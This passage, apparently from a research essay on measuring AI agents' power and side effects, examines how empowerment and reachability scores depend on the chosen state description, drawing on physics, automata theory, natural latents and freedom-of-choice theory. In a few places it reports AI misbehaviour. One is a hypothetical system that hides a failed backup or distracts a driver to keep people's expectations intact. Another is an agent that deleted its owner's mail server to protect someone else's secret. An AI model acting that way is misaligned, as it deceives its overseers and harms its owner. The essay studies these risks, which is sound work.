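When the state is the exact physical microstate, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of action sequences, as it did when the transcript was the state. An agent without permissions again scores as high as one with full access, because even refused calls disturb the server in slightly different ways. Relative reachability has the opposite problem. Even the agent's worst action would score almost exactly zero, because the agent can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible microstates. A million choices among ten actions lead to at most 10^1,000,000 microstates, while matter with 10²⁴ coordinates would have 2^(10²⁴) even if each coordinate could take only two values.

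Physicists face a similar choice when they calculate entropy. Boltzmann's formula is:

S = k log W

Here k is a constant, and W is the number of microstates that fit the quantities the experimenter has specified, such as pressure and volume. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) notes that experimenters seldom specify more than four quantities. Two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either making a mistake if they have specified different quantities. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments uses its temperature and pressure, and another uses its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. Each set has its own entropy function, so asking for "the" entropy of the crystal is meaningless until someone chooses the variables.

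A hypothetical example from Jaynes shows that the choice of state description has physical consequences. Suppose argon consists of two kinds that behave identically, except that only one can pass through an undiscovered element called Whifnium. Today's physicists assign no change in entropy when the two kinds mix, and all their measurements are consistent with that. A later physicist with a Whifnium piston assigns an increase to the same mixing and can get work out of it. For one mole of gas at 300 kelvin, half of each kind, the piston yields about 860 joules. Adding a second piston that lets only the other kind through brings the total to about 1,730 joules.

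The later physicist's larger figure reflects a new means of control, much as an agent's score can rise when it gains an API call. Jaynes denies that this makes entropy subjective, since the number of fish somebody catches is an objective fact even though it depends on what they know about fish. Someone who controls a variable that another observer has left out can also seem to break the second law of thermodynamics. The role manager discussed earlier could similarly surprise a monitor whose description has no role table.

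Not all physicists share this view of entropy. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends Boltzmann's entropy as a property of an individual system, because each microstate has a definite Boltzmann entropy. But calculating it requires grouping microstates that look the same on a large scale, and somebody has to decide what counts as looking the same. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (2001) is closer to Jaynes and holds that a system has many entropies, and that which one to use depends on the resolution of the experiment.

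### The smallest description that preserves behaviour

Another approach is to start with all possible histories and merge those whose differences can't affect anything that happens later. Computer scientists have known since 1957 how to do this for finite automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if no continuation would make the machine accept one and reject the other. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the number of classes of equivalent strings equals the number of states in the smallest machine that accepts the same strings, and that machine is unique apart from the names of its states. For example, suppose each symbol flips a switch that starts off, and the machine accepts if the switch ends up on. The infinitely many strings then fall into two classes, those with an odd number of flips and those with an even number.

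*Bisimulation* extends this idea to Markov decision processes. It merges as many states as possible, provided that any two merged states s and s′ meet two conditions for every action a and every merged state m:

Observation in s = observation in s′

P(next merged state is m | s, a) = P(next merged state is m | s′, a)

The second condition is the one for safe merging, and the first adds that merged states must look alike. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) states the definition with rewards in place of observations. Bisimulation needs some such initial distinction to keep states apart. In one of the paper's examples, four states all give the same reward, and bisimulation merges them into one. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapts the standard method for shrinking automata so that it can start from any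 initial grouping of states and find the coarsest refinement that meets the condition for safe merging.

The toy workspace has 65 states when the model records the order of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent can list the files and check whether the message has gone out, but no call returns the log and the log affects nothing. The method first groups the 65 states by what the agent would observe, which gives 16 groups. It then checks whether any action takes states in the same group to different groups. Deleting a given file, for example, leads to the same new group whatever order the earlier actions came in. No action separates the states in a group, so the method stops at 16 states. If one call returns the whole log, all 65 states look different from the start and none merge.

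A call might also return only the latest entry. That leaves 33 states, one for the empty log and 32 for the possible combinations of what the agent has done and what it did last.

An agent that observes very little can still need a description with many states. Suppose it can find out only whether the folder is empty. A folder containing just file A and one containing just file B look the same, but deleting file A empties the first and leaves the second unchanged. Deletions can distinguish any two sets of files in this way, so the smallest description has 8 states instead of 2. It leaves out the message because nothing the agent can observe depends on it.

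The table gives the scores for an agent with at least four steps. The last column is the undiscounted relative reachability score for deleting one file.

| What the calls return | States | Empowerment at the start | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the folder is empty | 8 | 3 bits | 0.5 |
| Which files exist and whether the message has gone out | 16 | 4 bits | 0.5 |
| The same, plus the latest log entry | 33 | 5.04 bits | 0.61 |
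| The same, plus the whole log | 65 | 6.02 bits | 0.75 |

For any one row, two analysts who know how the workspace behaves and agree on the calls must arrive at the same states, though perhaps under different names. But the rows differ even though the agent can do the same things to the same files in all of them.

### Building states from histories

An analyst who can't see inside the software can apply the same idea to the record of calls and replies. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) put two histories in the same *causal state* if they lead to the same probabilities of future outputs for every possible series of future inputs. No other grouping of histories that predicts equally well stores less information. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) uses the same construction for processes without inputs.

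Causal states can summarise histories of any length. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is a process that produces 1s only in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to predict the next one, because the current block of 1s may have started earlier. But two states are enough, one for an even number of 1s so far in the current block and one for an odd number.

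Because the definition holds future inputs fixed, the states depend on what the analyst treats as input and output, but not on what a particular agent tends to do. The amount of information the states hold does depend on the agent's behaviour. In one small example, identical inputs keep the system in a single state, which holds 0 bits, while coin-flip inputs spread it evenly over two states, which hold 1 bit. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence on behaviour by taking the maximum over all inputs, as empowerment does.

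*Predictive state representations* define a state as a list of predictions. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, use "tests", which are sequences of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability that its observations would follow if the agent took the test's actions. A table of these predictions has a row for every history and a column for every test. If the table has rank k, then k well-chosen tests are enough, because every other prediction is a weighted sum of those k. For the 16-state workspace, k is 16. An analyst who used products as well as sums could use only four tests, one for each file and one for the message.

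Bisimulation and causal states usually agree, but they can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose one server draws the result of a raffle when the agent enters, and another waits until the agent opens the results page. No sequence of calls could reveal which server the agent is using, so the two have the same causal states. They are not bisimilar, however, because the first server fixes the result before the agent can see it. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that bisimulation is the finer relation in general, and Castro, Panangaden and Precup show in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the relationship changes with how much the agent can observe.

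For software agents, causal states are useful mainly because they merge transcripts that don't differ in what can happen next. In the earlier example based on *τ-bench*, a weak agent chose among eight calls that all failed with different messages. If the failures don't affect what any later call returns, all eight histories lead to the same causal state, and the agent scores 0 bits instead of 3. An agent that has permanently lost its permissions also scores 0, however many different refusals it receives. If the server counts failed calls towards a rate limit, or lets the agent read its error log, some of these histories lead to different causal states.

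### What the smallest description keeps and drops

A minimal description keeps every difference that some call can reveal, however trivial, including readable modification times. Agent X, which can write ten letters in a scratch field that nobody else reads, still scores 47 bits if it can read the field back, while Agent Y, which controls five administrator accounts, scores 5 bits.

A state description based on the agent's own interface also leaves out anything that the agent's calls can't reveal. If the agent can send a message but never learns whether it arrived, the description leaves out the message even if the recipient acts on it. An evaluator worried about side effects therefore shouldn't base the description on that interface. One alternative is to pool the calls of everyone who uses the system. If the agent can't read the log but an auditor can, the pooled description has 65 states,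 and the evaluator can use it for both the agent and the auditor.

Pooling the calls of several users removes the dependence on any single agent, but the description still depends on which users the evaluator includes. Adding a user either leaves the description unchanged or splits some of its states. For example, including an engineer who can read the raw disk adds the layout of storage blocks, and including a laboratory that could measure individual particles would bring the description closer to the full physical state.

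Bisimulation's exactness also causes practical trouble, because it treats two servers as different if sending a message fails 1% of the time on one and 1.001% of the time on the other. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance that changes smoothly with the probabilities. If two states give the same reward and lead to success with probabilities p and q, and otherwise to the same failure, their distance is at most |p − q|, or 0.00001 here. An analyst can then merge nearby states, but has to choose a tolerance, and merging by tolerance can be inconsistent, as the chain of phone listings in the web-testing example showed.

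Testing a real service also takes many calls. If the service allows 100 calls an hour, an agent that has made no calls and an agent that has made one will get identical replies to their next 99 calls and different replies to the hundredth. An analyst who tried only shorter sequences would wrongly treat the two situations as the same state. If the analyst has a complete model instead, the method that Ferns and colleagues describe takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. For ten actions and a million states, that is about 10¹⁹.

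### The software's own schema

A database already has a state description of sorts in its *schema*, which defines the tables, the columns in each table and the values each column may hold. The schema is the same for every agent that uses the database, and an evaluator can look it up. It also covers changes that a particular agent can't observe. For example, an agent that can't open the sent folder still adds a row to the table of sent messages when it sends a message.

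But a schema reflects what its designers needed. Suppose an order can be pending, shipped or delivered. One designer stores this in a single column with three permitted values. Another uses two yes-or-no columns, "shipped" and "delivered", which also allow the nonsensical combination of delivered but not shipped. An agent that can write freely to these columns can reach three states per order under the first design (log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits) and four under the second (2 bits). If a company with 1,000 orders switches from the first design to the second, the agent's score rises by about 415 bits, but the agent gains no useful ability.

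A schema doesn't rank its columns by importance either. The scratch field and the administrator settings are both ordinary columns, so X again scores far higher than Y.

A schema also leaves out some things that affect what happens next, usually cached replies and often the number of calls remaining in the hour. An analyst who treats its tables as the complete state can therefore make false predictions. A schema works better as a rule for deciding which end results differ, with a more detailed model used for prediction. *τ-bench* uses its database in roughly this way.

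The larger problem is that a schema covers only its own system. When an agent emails a customer, the database may record the email, but the customer's reaction happens outside that system. An agent that works with a company's records, its bank and a code-hosting site deals with three schemas, and the evaluator probably can't see all of them. Even if they could, one person might appear as a customer in one schema and an account holder in another, and someone would have to decide whether the two records describe the same person.

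### Would different observers settle on the same summaries?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that many different minds would settle on the same *natural abstractions*. He argues that most details of one part of the world are useless for predicting distant parts, so observers with limited capacity will tend to keep the same few useful facts. If he is right, the environment itself might determine a good state description.

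Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result of this kind. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain those predictions with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses. Her latent must meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other, given the latent.
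- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two regions of a gas at equilibrium, if the regions are far enough apart. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

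The proof assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, so it must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Redundancy makes Alice's latent one of the things they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so his latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers.

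The result tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

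In software, the conditions favour some familiar descriptions. Suppose two servers hold copies of the same database, and each arranges its own storage. Either disk is enough to recover the rows. Given the rows, the layout of one disk is little help in predicting the layout of the other. The rows are therefore roughly a natural latent, while the exact bytes aren't, which is a principled reason to describe the database by its rows.

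But the scratch field is also on both disks. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent determines everything that each part contains redundantly, so the latent here would have to include all ten letters. Comparing one system at two times gives a similar result. Anyone can recover the early entries of a permanent log from any later state, so the latent would also include the action log that Turner and Ofer argued about.

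A more serious problem is that the redundancy requirement excludes anything that exists in only one place. If one server holds the only copy of a file, the other server doesn't determine the file's contents, so they can't be part of a natural latent between the two disks. A side-effect measure built on that latent would miss the deletion of an irreplaceable file, the kind of loss that is most important to detect. Comparing the same disk at two times could bring the file's contents into the latent, but the state description would then depend on the analyst's choice of comparison.

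Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob must agree on predictions and on how to divide what they observe into parts, and that a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if each part determines the same shared value and the parts are independent once that value is known. Their theorem assumes that such a latent exists, so it does not establish how often real software has one that is useful for measuring power.

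The evidence that minds converge on the same concepts is suggestive but indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and that people can often merge parts of different networks successfully. However, *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted categories from two early language models, ELMo and BERT, and found clear differences. ELMo had a distinct category for people, and BERT had one for dates. This is weak evidence against convergence, because the models are very old by the standards of 2026 and the method could miss categories that were present. Shared concepts also wouldn't settle how finely to divide states, since two people can both understand what a file is and still disagree about whether an edited file is a new state.

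### Why similarity can't choose a description

A 1960s theorem by the physicist Satosi Watanabe is a more general obstacle. It is called the "ugly duckling theorem" because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, if similarity means the number of shared properties and every property counts equally.

The toy workspace, for example, has 16 states, and a property is any set of them, such as those in which file A exists or those in which exactly two files exist. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sets, and any two different states appear together in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them. The untouched workspace therefore shares as many properties with a workspace that has lost one file as with one that has lost everything. An analyst who wants to merge "similar" states has to give some properties more weight than others.

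Counting only the simplest properties still requires choosing a vocabulary, because which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary. Suppose two files, A and B, both exist. If the vocabulary is "A exists" and "B exists", deleting A changes one fact and deleting both files changes two. If it is "A exists" and "A and B have the same status", deleting A changes two facts and deleting both files changes only one, even though both vocabularies can describe the same four situations.

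Watanabe's theorem leaves out how the software behaves. If one call deletes A but deleting both files takes two calls, that is a reason to prefer the first vocabulary. Bisimulation and natural latents both avoid the theorem's conclusion by adding information of this kind. Bisimulation uses actions and observations, and natural latents use probabilities and a division of the world into parts.

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) accepts that empowerment depends on the state description. The paper defines empowerment for a starting state, a number of steps and an "output lens", a rule for which features of the final state count. Tsiokos regards this dependence as part of describing a system at a particular scale, and compares scores only when the lens and the other choices match. In one experiment, an agent moves around a ring and only its position counts. Making the effect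 of a move depend on its timing leaves the one-step score at 1.05 bits but raises the two-step score from 1.12 to 1.66 bits.

The paper also tests whether a set of labels is stable. For each label, it finds the label that most often follows two steps later, then checks whether repeating the procedure gives the same answer. When the labels hid whether the agent had been damaged, every label failed if the agent couldn't repair itself, and none failed if it could. The quality of this description therefore depended on what the agent did. A description with a single label would always pass, so the test alone isn't enough to choose a description. Tsiokos says discovering the right interface is outside the paper's scope.

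### Arbitrary, relative to an interface, or relative to a purpose?

There are reasons to favour one state description over another, and an analysis that depends on a chosen description can still be wrong. The earlier model that ignored the rate limit made false predictions about when calls would fail. Tsiokos gives another example, in which an outside schedule determines what happens and the agent's actions have no effect. An analyst who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action calculates 1 bit of empowerment, but the correct score is 0.

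The smallest behaviour-preserving description is better described as *relative to an interface*. The workspace has 16 states for an agent that can't read the log and 65 for one that can. As in Jaynes's point about fish, a result can depend on what somebody can observe and control and still be a fact that others can check. Turner's claim that an agent's encoding determines the states is right in this sense, but it doesn't give an evaluator a common scale for agents with different interfaces.

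A state description also depends on its purpose, even when everyone agrees on the interface. Suppose a backup engineer and a compliance officer can both read everything in the workspace, including its log. The engineer wants to know which files the agent could destroy, so only the 8 sets of files count as different outcomes. The officer needs to know what the agent did and in what order, so all 65 logs count as different outcomes. They can use the same model and agree on every prediction, yet the engineer will report 3 bits of empowerment and the officer 6.02.

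## Can goals or values decide which differences count?

The backup engineer and the compliance officer reported different scores for the same workspace because they cared about different things. A measure could count a difference between states only if it changes what somebody can achieve. However many states the model has, reordering a log that nobody reads would then count for nothing, while deleting the only copy of a contract would count for a lot.

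### Turner's argument about impact

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argues that some events feel like a big deal because they change people's attainable utility, meaning how well people can get what they want. He rejects the more obvious explanation that these events change the world a lot, by moving many particles or by turning one kind of object into another.

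The argument concerns changes in people's ontology, meaning their beliefs about what the world is made of. Turner asks readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, and predicts that it would feel the same as usual. If the feeling of impact depended directly on the details of the world as each person describes them, this confusion should disrupt the feeling too.

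If the feeling that something is a big deal depended on a fixed description rather than on goals, it should survive an *ontological crisis*, as when someone reads a physics textbook and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner remembers having such a crisis and being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. Turner thinks this happens because people in such a crisis no longer know whether they want anything.

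A thought experiment and one person's memory are weak evidence. Turner's other example is more persuasive. If someone rearranged stars that we can never reach, the state of the world would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us.

Turner concedes that the choice of ontology still matters a little. An ontology that treats everything as a single state would be too ridiculous to use, and any ontology has to represent whatever the person cares about. In the toy workspace, a model that records only whether the folder is empty can't represent a wish to keep file A. Goals therefore set a minimum level of detail for a state description but no maximum, though in Turner's view extra detail does no harm.

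In the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Ricardo Meneghin doubted that jumbling the stars is a huge change, because only someone with a full description of the universe could calculate that it is. A useful agent's own description would ignore the air it displaces and represent people in detail, so Meneghin expected changes in that description to be a good measure of impact. This relies on the agent representing people accurately. The model in AISI's July 2026 test often failed to do so, describing a real maintainer as a simulated character.

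Another commenter, riceissa, objected that an AI system would need to understand human values, and the ontology people use, in detail to work out which actions have a high impact. Once a system had learned all that, riceissa wasn't sure what an impact measure would add. Matthew Barnett replied that a slightly wrong list of goals in an impact measure probably wouldn't be catastrophic, whereas a slightly wrong objective might be. Barnett cited Turner and colleagues' finding that their agents tended to stay able to pursue the correct goal even when it wasn't on the list. Turner agreed, and added that the theory was meant to explain why people find things impactful, not to serve as a guide to what anyone should build.

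Wentworth pointed out that people's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, some of which may not exist. For example, someone might want the local ghosts to be happy. A system that protected how well this person *expects* to do could deceive them, while one that protected how well they *really* do would have to know what makes a ghost happy. Similarly, if a manager wrongly believes that last night's backup worked, a system could preserve the manager's expectations by hiding the failure. Turner accepted the objection and gave another example, in which a system distracts someone who would otherwise realise that they are about to drive off a cliff.

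### A list of goals instead of a list of states

An analyst who averages over reward functions has to choose goals instead of states. Suppose the agent in the toy workspace permanently deletes file A. The table shows the agent's average loss of attainable utility under six lists of goals. A goal is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't.

| Goals on the list | Loss from deleting file A |
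|---|---|
| Empty the folder | 0 |
| Keep A; keep B; keep C; send the message | 0.25 |
| Those four and their opposites | 0.125 |
| One goal for each of the 16 states | 0.5 |
| One goal for each of the 65 action logs | 0.75 |
| Keep all three files | 1 |

Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility. The rows with one goal per state or per log give the same scores as relative reachability, so they have the same counting problem.

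The four goals about keeping files and sending the message do better. None of them depends on the log, so the loss is 0.25 whether the model has 16 states or 65. More generally, unlike a count of states, a score based on goals the analyst has fixed doesn't change when the description is refined, provided the coarser description could already express those goals and make correct predictions.

However, the analyst can split goals just as easily as states. If seven departments use file A, the list might include seven separate goals of the form "keep A available to this department". The deletion then defeats 7 of 10 goals, a loss of 0.7. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, which adds up goals, has the same weakness. A person who can get an invoice paid or leave it unpaid has 1 bit of power, but 3.2 bits if the list has a separate goal for payment on each of eight dates.

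Turner said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that later experiments in larger environments needed only one random extra goal, compared with five in the small grids. But drawing goals at random does not avoid the choice of which differences count, because the goals are drawn over whatever states the programmers chose to record. If those states included a log of every action, most of the goals would depend on the log, as in Turner's exchange with Ofer about POWER.

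An analyst also has to decide whose abilities to measure. Daniel Filan, interviewing Turner, observed that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it, whereas Turner's method measures what the robot can no longer do. Turner said convenience was a large part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities, since a person's possible actions are hard to specify.

The agent's abilities are a reasonable substitute for the person's when both depend on the same things. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its own mail server to protect a secret for someone other than its owner, without realising that its owner would lose email too. A penalty on the agent's lost abilities should have applied here, because the agent also lost its email. With a second mail account, the agent might have received only a small penalty, though the owner would have lost just as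 much.

### Learning weights from people

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the list of states but gives each state a weight, since people often value being able to reach some states much more than others. Relative reachability would then be a weighted sum of the losses. They propose learning the weights from human feedback.

Weights can correct some of the distortion caused by splitting one state into several. An earlier example had seven states for different versions of a file's text and one for the deleted file. Suppose people give a weight of 1/2 to the file existing and 1/2 to it being gone, and the analyst divides the first half equally among the seven versions. The table compares this with equal weights for all eight states, and with a list of two goals, "the file exists in some version" and "the file is gone".

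| Before the deletion | Equal weights | Half the weight shared among versions | Two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can switch between versions | 7/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent can't change the version | 1/8 | 1/14 | 1/2 |

Sharing the weight gives a sensible answer when the agent could reach all seven versions. But when the agent couldn't change the text, the deletion removes only the current version from its reach, so the loss is just 1/14. Weights on single states can't express "any version will do". The two-goal list avoids this problem because a goal can cover a set of states, and the agent achieves it by reaching any one of them. If people care about a particular difference, such as which version survives, they can add a goal for it.

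The design of the rating form also affects the weights. Suppose a reviewer rates a customer record 8 out of 10 for importance. If the form instead lists the record's ten fields separately and the reviewer rates each one 4, the record's total is 40. Asking reviewers to divide a fixed total among the items would limit this inflation, but they could still weight only the differences listed on the form. If it lists only files, for example, they can't give any weight to a colleague's trust.

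Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how well an agent could learn a general rule for avoiding side effects from human oversight, because this depends on how varied the examples are and how well the agent generalises from them. They expect a built-in penalty to be more robust, and suggest combining it with oversight so that people would need to give less feedback. Learning the penalty's weights from people would make it less robust, because a loss that no reviewer anticipated might get almost no weight.

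### When economists counted options

Economists and philosophers had already met this problem when they tried to measure freedom. If one person can choose from the set of options A and another from the set B, who is freer? Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three plausible axioms, which Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states compactly:

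- Having only x gives as much freedom as having only y.
- Having both x and y gives more freedom than having only x.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that if a ranking satisfies all three conditions and is transitive (A ≥ B and B ≥ C imply A ≥ C), it must rank sets by the number of options they contain. They themselves call this principle "naive".

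An example shows how the axioms imply this result. Suppose one traveller can take only a train and another only a red bus. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If both can also take a blue bus, they are still equally free by the third axiom, so a choice between a train and a blue bus gives no more freedom than a choice between a red bus and a blue bus. But most people would say that two buses that differ only in colour are hardly two options.

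The theorem matters for software agents because the number of reachable states satisfies all three axioms, and in a deterministic world, empowerment ranks agents the same way that number does. An evaluator who dislikes the results has to reject at least one axiom. The bus example is a reason to reject the third axiom, because a new option should add less when the set already contains a similar one.

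Ryan describes a later rule by Pattanaik and Xu that scores a set of options by counting groups of similar options. The analyst decides which pairs of options are similar, then divides the set into the fewest groups in which all the options are similar to one another. The two buses form one group and the train another, so the score is two.

This rule also helps with the chain of near-duplicate web pages, where a crawler's count depended on which page it saw first. Suppose a shop has 181 versions of a page, listing from 20 to 200 phones, and two versions are similar if they differ by at most one phone. The smallest possible number of groups is 91, regardless of the order in which the crawler sees the pages. The analyst still has to choose the threshold, and allowing a difference of ten phones reduces the number of groups to 17.

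Another approach treats options as points in space. According to Ryan, *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) considers rankings in which an option that lies between existing ones adds nothing. This would stop modification times from inflating an agent's score, since being able to save a file at any second of a minute would count for no more than being able to save it only at the first or last second. But it requires coordinates for every option, and it isn't obvious where "grant administrator rights" lies in relation to "save at 12:05".

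More elaborate versions don't seem to remove the difficulty. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) examined several ways to make a ranking sensitive to variety without using anyone's preferences. Each led to an impossibility result, meaning no ranking could satisfy all the conditions at once. The method of measuring the distance between an option and a set was crucial.

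As a counterexample to the second axiom, Potoms and Lauwers imagine adding the option of being beheaded at dawn to twelve equally good options. They quote Pattanaik and Xu as accepting that this wouldn't normally make anyone freer. One remedy is to judge a set of options by what people might want from it. Ryan describes methods that take a range of possible preferences, find the best option in the set under each preference, and combine the results. POWER has much the same form, with reward functions in place of preferences.

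For an AI agent, a terrible option may be the most important one to count. If an agent can destroy a company's backups, an evaluator will want the score to include this ability even if no reasonable person would want to use it. Weighting options by how good they are for the person choosing is therefore the wrong way to measure how dangerous an agent is to other people.

### Traffic lights and worship

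The philosopher Charles Taylor also gives a reason to reject the first axiom. In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, he compares the freedom a driver loses at a traffic light with the freedom a believer loses when a government forbids worship. A light may stop a driver more often than a believer would go to worship, so counting prevented acts could make the light the greater restriction. Taylor thinks this is absurd, because religion is far more significant to people than crossing a junction a minute earlier.

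Applied to software agents, Taylor's view would give agent X, with its unread scratch field, a score close to zero, and agent Y, with its control over administrator rights, a much higher one. This matches most people's judgement, but an evaluator would first have to decide how significant each ability is and to whom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* questions whether, if we weight options by their value, "overall freedom" adds anything to the claim that people should have certain valuable freedoms. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls preferred to discuss specific liberties rather than an overall quantity of freedom. An evaluator could likewise publish a list of an agent's important abilities, such as making payments or granting access, without a total. Riceissa similarly objected to Turner, questioning what a general measure is for once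 we know what we value.

Ian Carter defends a measure of freedom that doesn't depend on values. In his view, the extent of a person's freedom depends on how much physical behaviour in space and time is open to them, good or bad. This is attractive for regulators because people who disagree about what is valuable could still agree on the measurement.

A physical measure can sometimes give Taylor's answer without accounting for religion's significance. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for one minute twice a day, and a ban keeps a believer from attending an hour-long service every week. The light takes up about 12 hours a year, while the ban prevents 52 hours of worship. But if each wait lasted five minutes, the light would take up about 61 hours and count as the greater restriction, which Taylor finds absurd.

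Carter counts combinations of acts as well as single acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a law that punishes an act leaves the act possible but rules out combining it with whatever the punishment prevents. Suppose an agent first decides whether to read a restricted file and then decides whether to do each of four other tasks. Without any sanction, it has 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the operator suspends the agent as soon as it reads the file, it has 16 combinations without the file and one with it, or 17 in total. The agent can still do any one of the five things, but nearly half of the combinations are gone. This loss would reduce empowerment calculated over whole histories, but it wouldn't appear in a list of permissions.

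Physical measurement works less well on software because the size of a change on disk has little to do with its consequences. Agent X can rewrite ten bytes, and agent Y can change as few as five bits. Y would probably overtake X if the measure included everything people could physically do with those administrator rights, such as halting deliveries. But following every physical consequence leads back to the full physical state, where even a refused call makes a difference. Carter's measure avoids judgements about value, but an analyst must still choose how finely to divide space and time and where to stop following the consequences.

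### Giving weights to attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, give weights to the attributes that options have, instead of to the options themselves. They were interested in questions such as which species to conserve. The diversity of a set S is:

v(S) = the sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one member of S has

Each attribute counts once, however many members of a set share it. In an example from the later chapter *Diversity*, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so a set that contains both gets the weight for "mammal" only once. If "mammal" is the only shared attribute that matters, whales and sharks together are worth the sum of their separate values, because sharks are not mammals.

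This adds little value for a second bus that differs only in colour. If "bus" and "train" each have a weight of 1 and each vehicle's colour has a weight of 0.05, then the red bus, the blue bus and a silver train are each worth 1.05 alone. The two buses together are worth 1.10, while the train and a bus are worth 2.10. The first two of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms still hold in this example, but the third fails, as it should.

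For the software agents, suppose the relevant attributes are "has administrator rights" and "lacks administrator rights" for each of the five accounts, all with a weight of 1. Agent Y can bring about all ten, so it scores 10. Agent X can't change the accounts, so all its outcomes share the same five attributes and it scores 5. (Subtracting what is already true would give Y a score of 5 and X a score of 0.)

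This result is fragile because the scratch field can hold so many different texts. If each distinct text also counts as an attribute, with the same small weight, agent X overtakes agent Y once that weight exceeds about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. An analyst who thinks the text hardly matters must therefore give each text a weight of exactly zero or limit the texts' combined weight.

The table shows how the various rules would compare the two agents.

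| Rule | Agent X (scratch field) | Agent Y (administrator rights) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every outcome | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 32 |
| Count groups, with all texts similar and all settings dissimilar | 1 | 32 |
| Weight by significance to people | close to zero | high |
| Measure the physical change on disk | 10 bytes | 5 bits |
| Weight attributes of the accounts only | 5 | 10 |

X ranks above Y if the rule is to count every outcome or to measure the change on disk. The other rules reverse that order, but only because somebody has already decided that the text in the field doesn't matter.

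Choosing attribute weights is also a lot of work. Nehring and Puppe note that n objects have 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for every non-empty set of objects that might share something. The toy workspace's 16 states therefore have 65,535 possible attributes. Asking people how dissimilar each state is from every other would take at most 16 × 15 = 240 judgements, but Nehring and Puppe prove that such judgements are enough only when the relevant attributes have a fairly simple structure. Objects described by several independent yes-or-no facts, as in the toy workspace, generally lack that structure.

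For example, suppose the four facts are whether files A, B and C exist and whether the agent has sent the message. Each fact contributes two attributes, one for true and one for false, and every attribute has a weight of 1. One agent can bring about any outcome in which exactly one fact is true. Another never sends the message, but can leave no files or any two of the three. Each agent has four possible outcomes, and any two outcomes of the same agent differ in exactly two facts, so pairwise comparisons give the same results for both agents. But the first agent can make each of the four facts true or false, which gives a diversity of 8. The second can change only the three facts about files, which gives a diversity of 7: six attributes for the files and one for the unsent message.

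### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

If a company changes its software after an evaluator has agreed on goals or weights, a goal that refers to the old database's tables may have no clear meaning in the new database. jollybard, a commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, thought Turner had exaggerated this kind of problem, because concepts such as "cat" or "vase" just get translated when an ontology changes. De Blanc had already tried to define such a translation mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

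De Blanc considers an agent with an old model of the world, in which its goal is defined, and a new model that it now thinks is more accurate. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes and the agent receives an observation. The method looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then:

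New value of s = the sum over old states t of φ(t | s) × the old value of t

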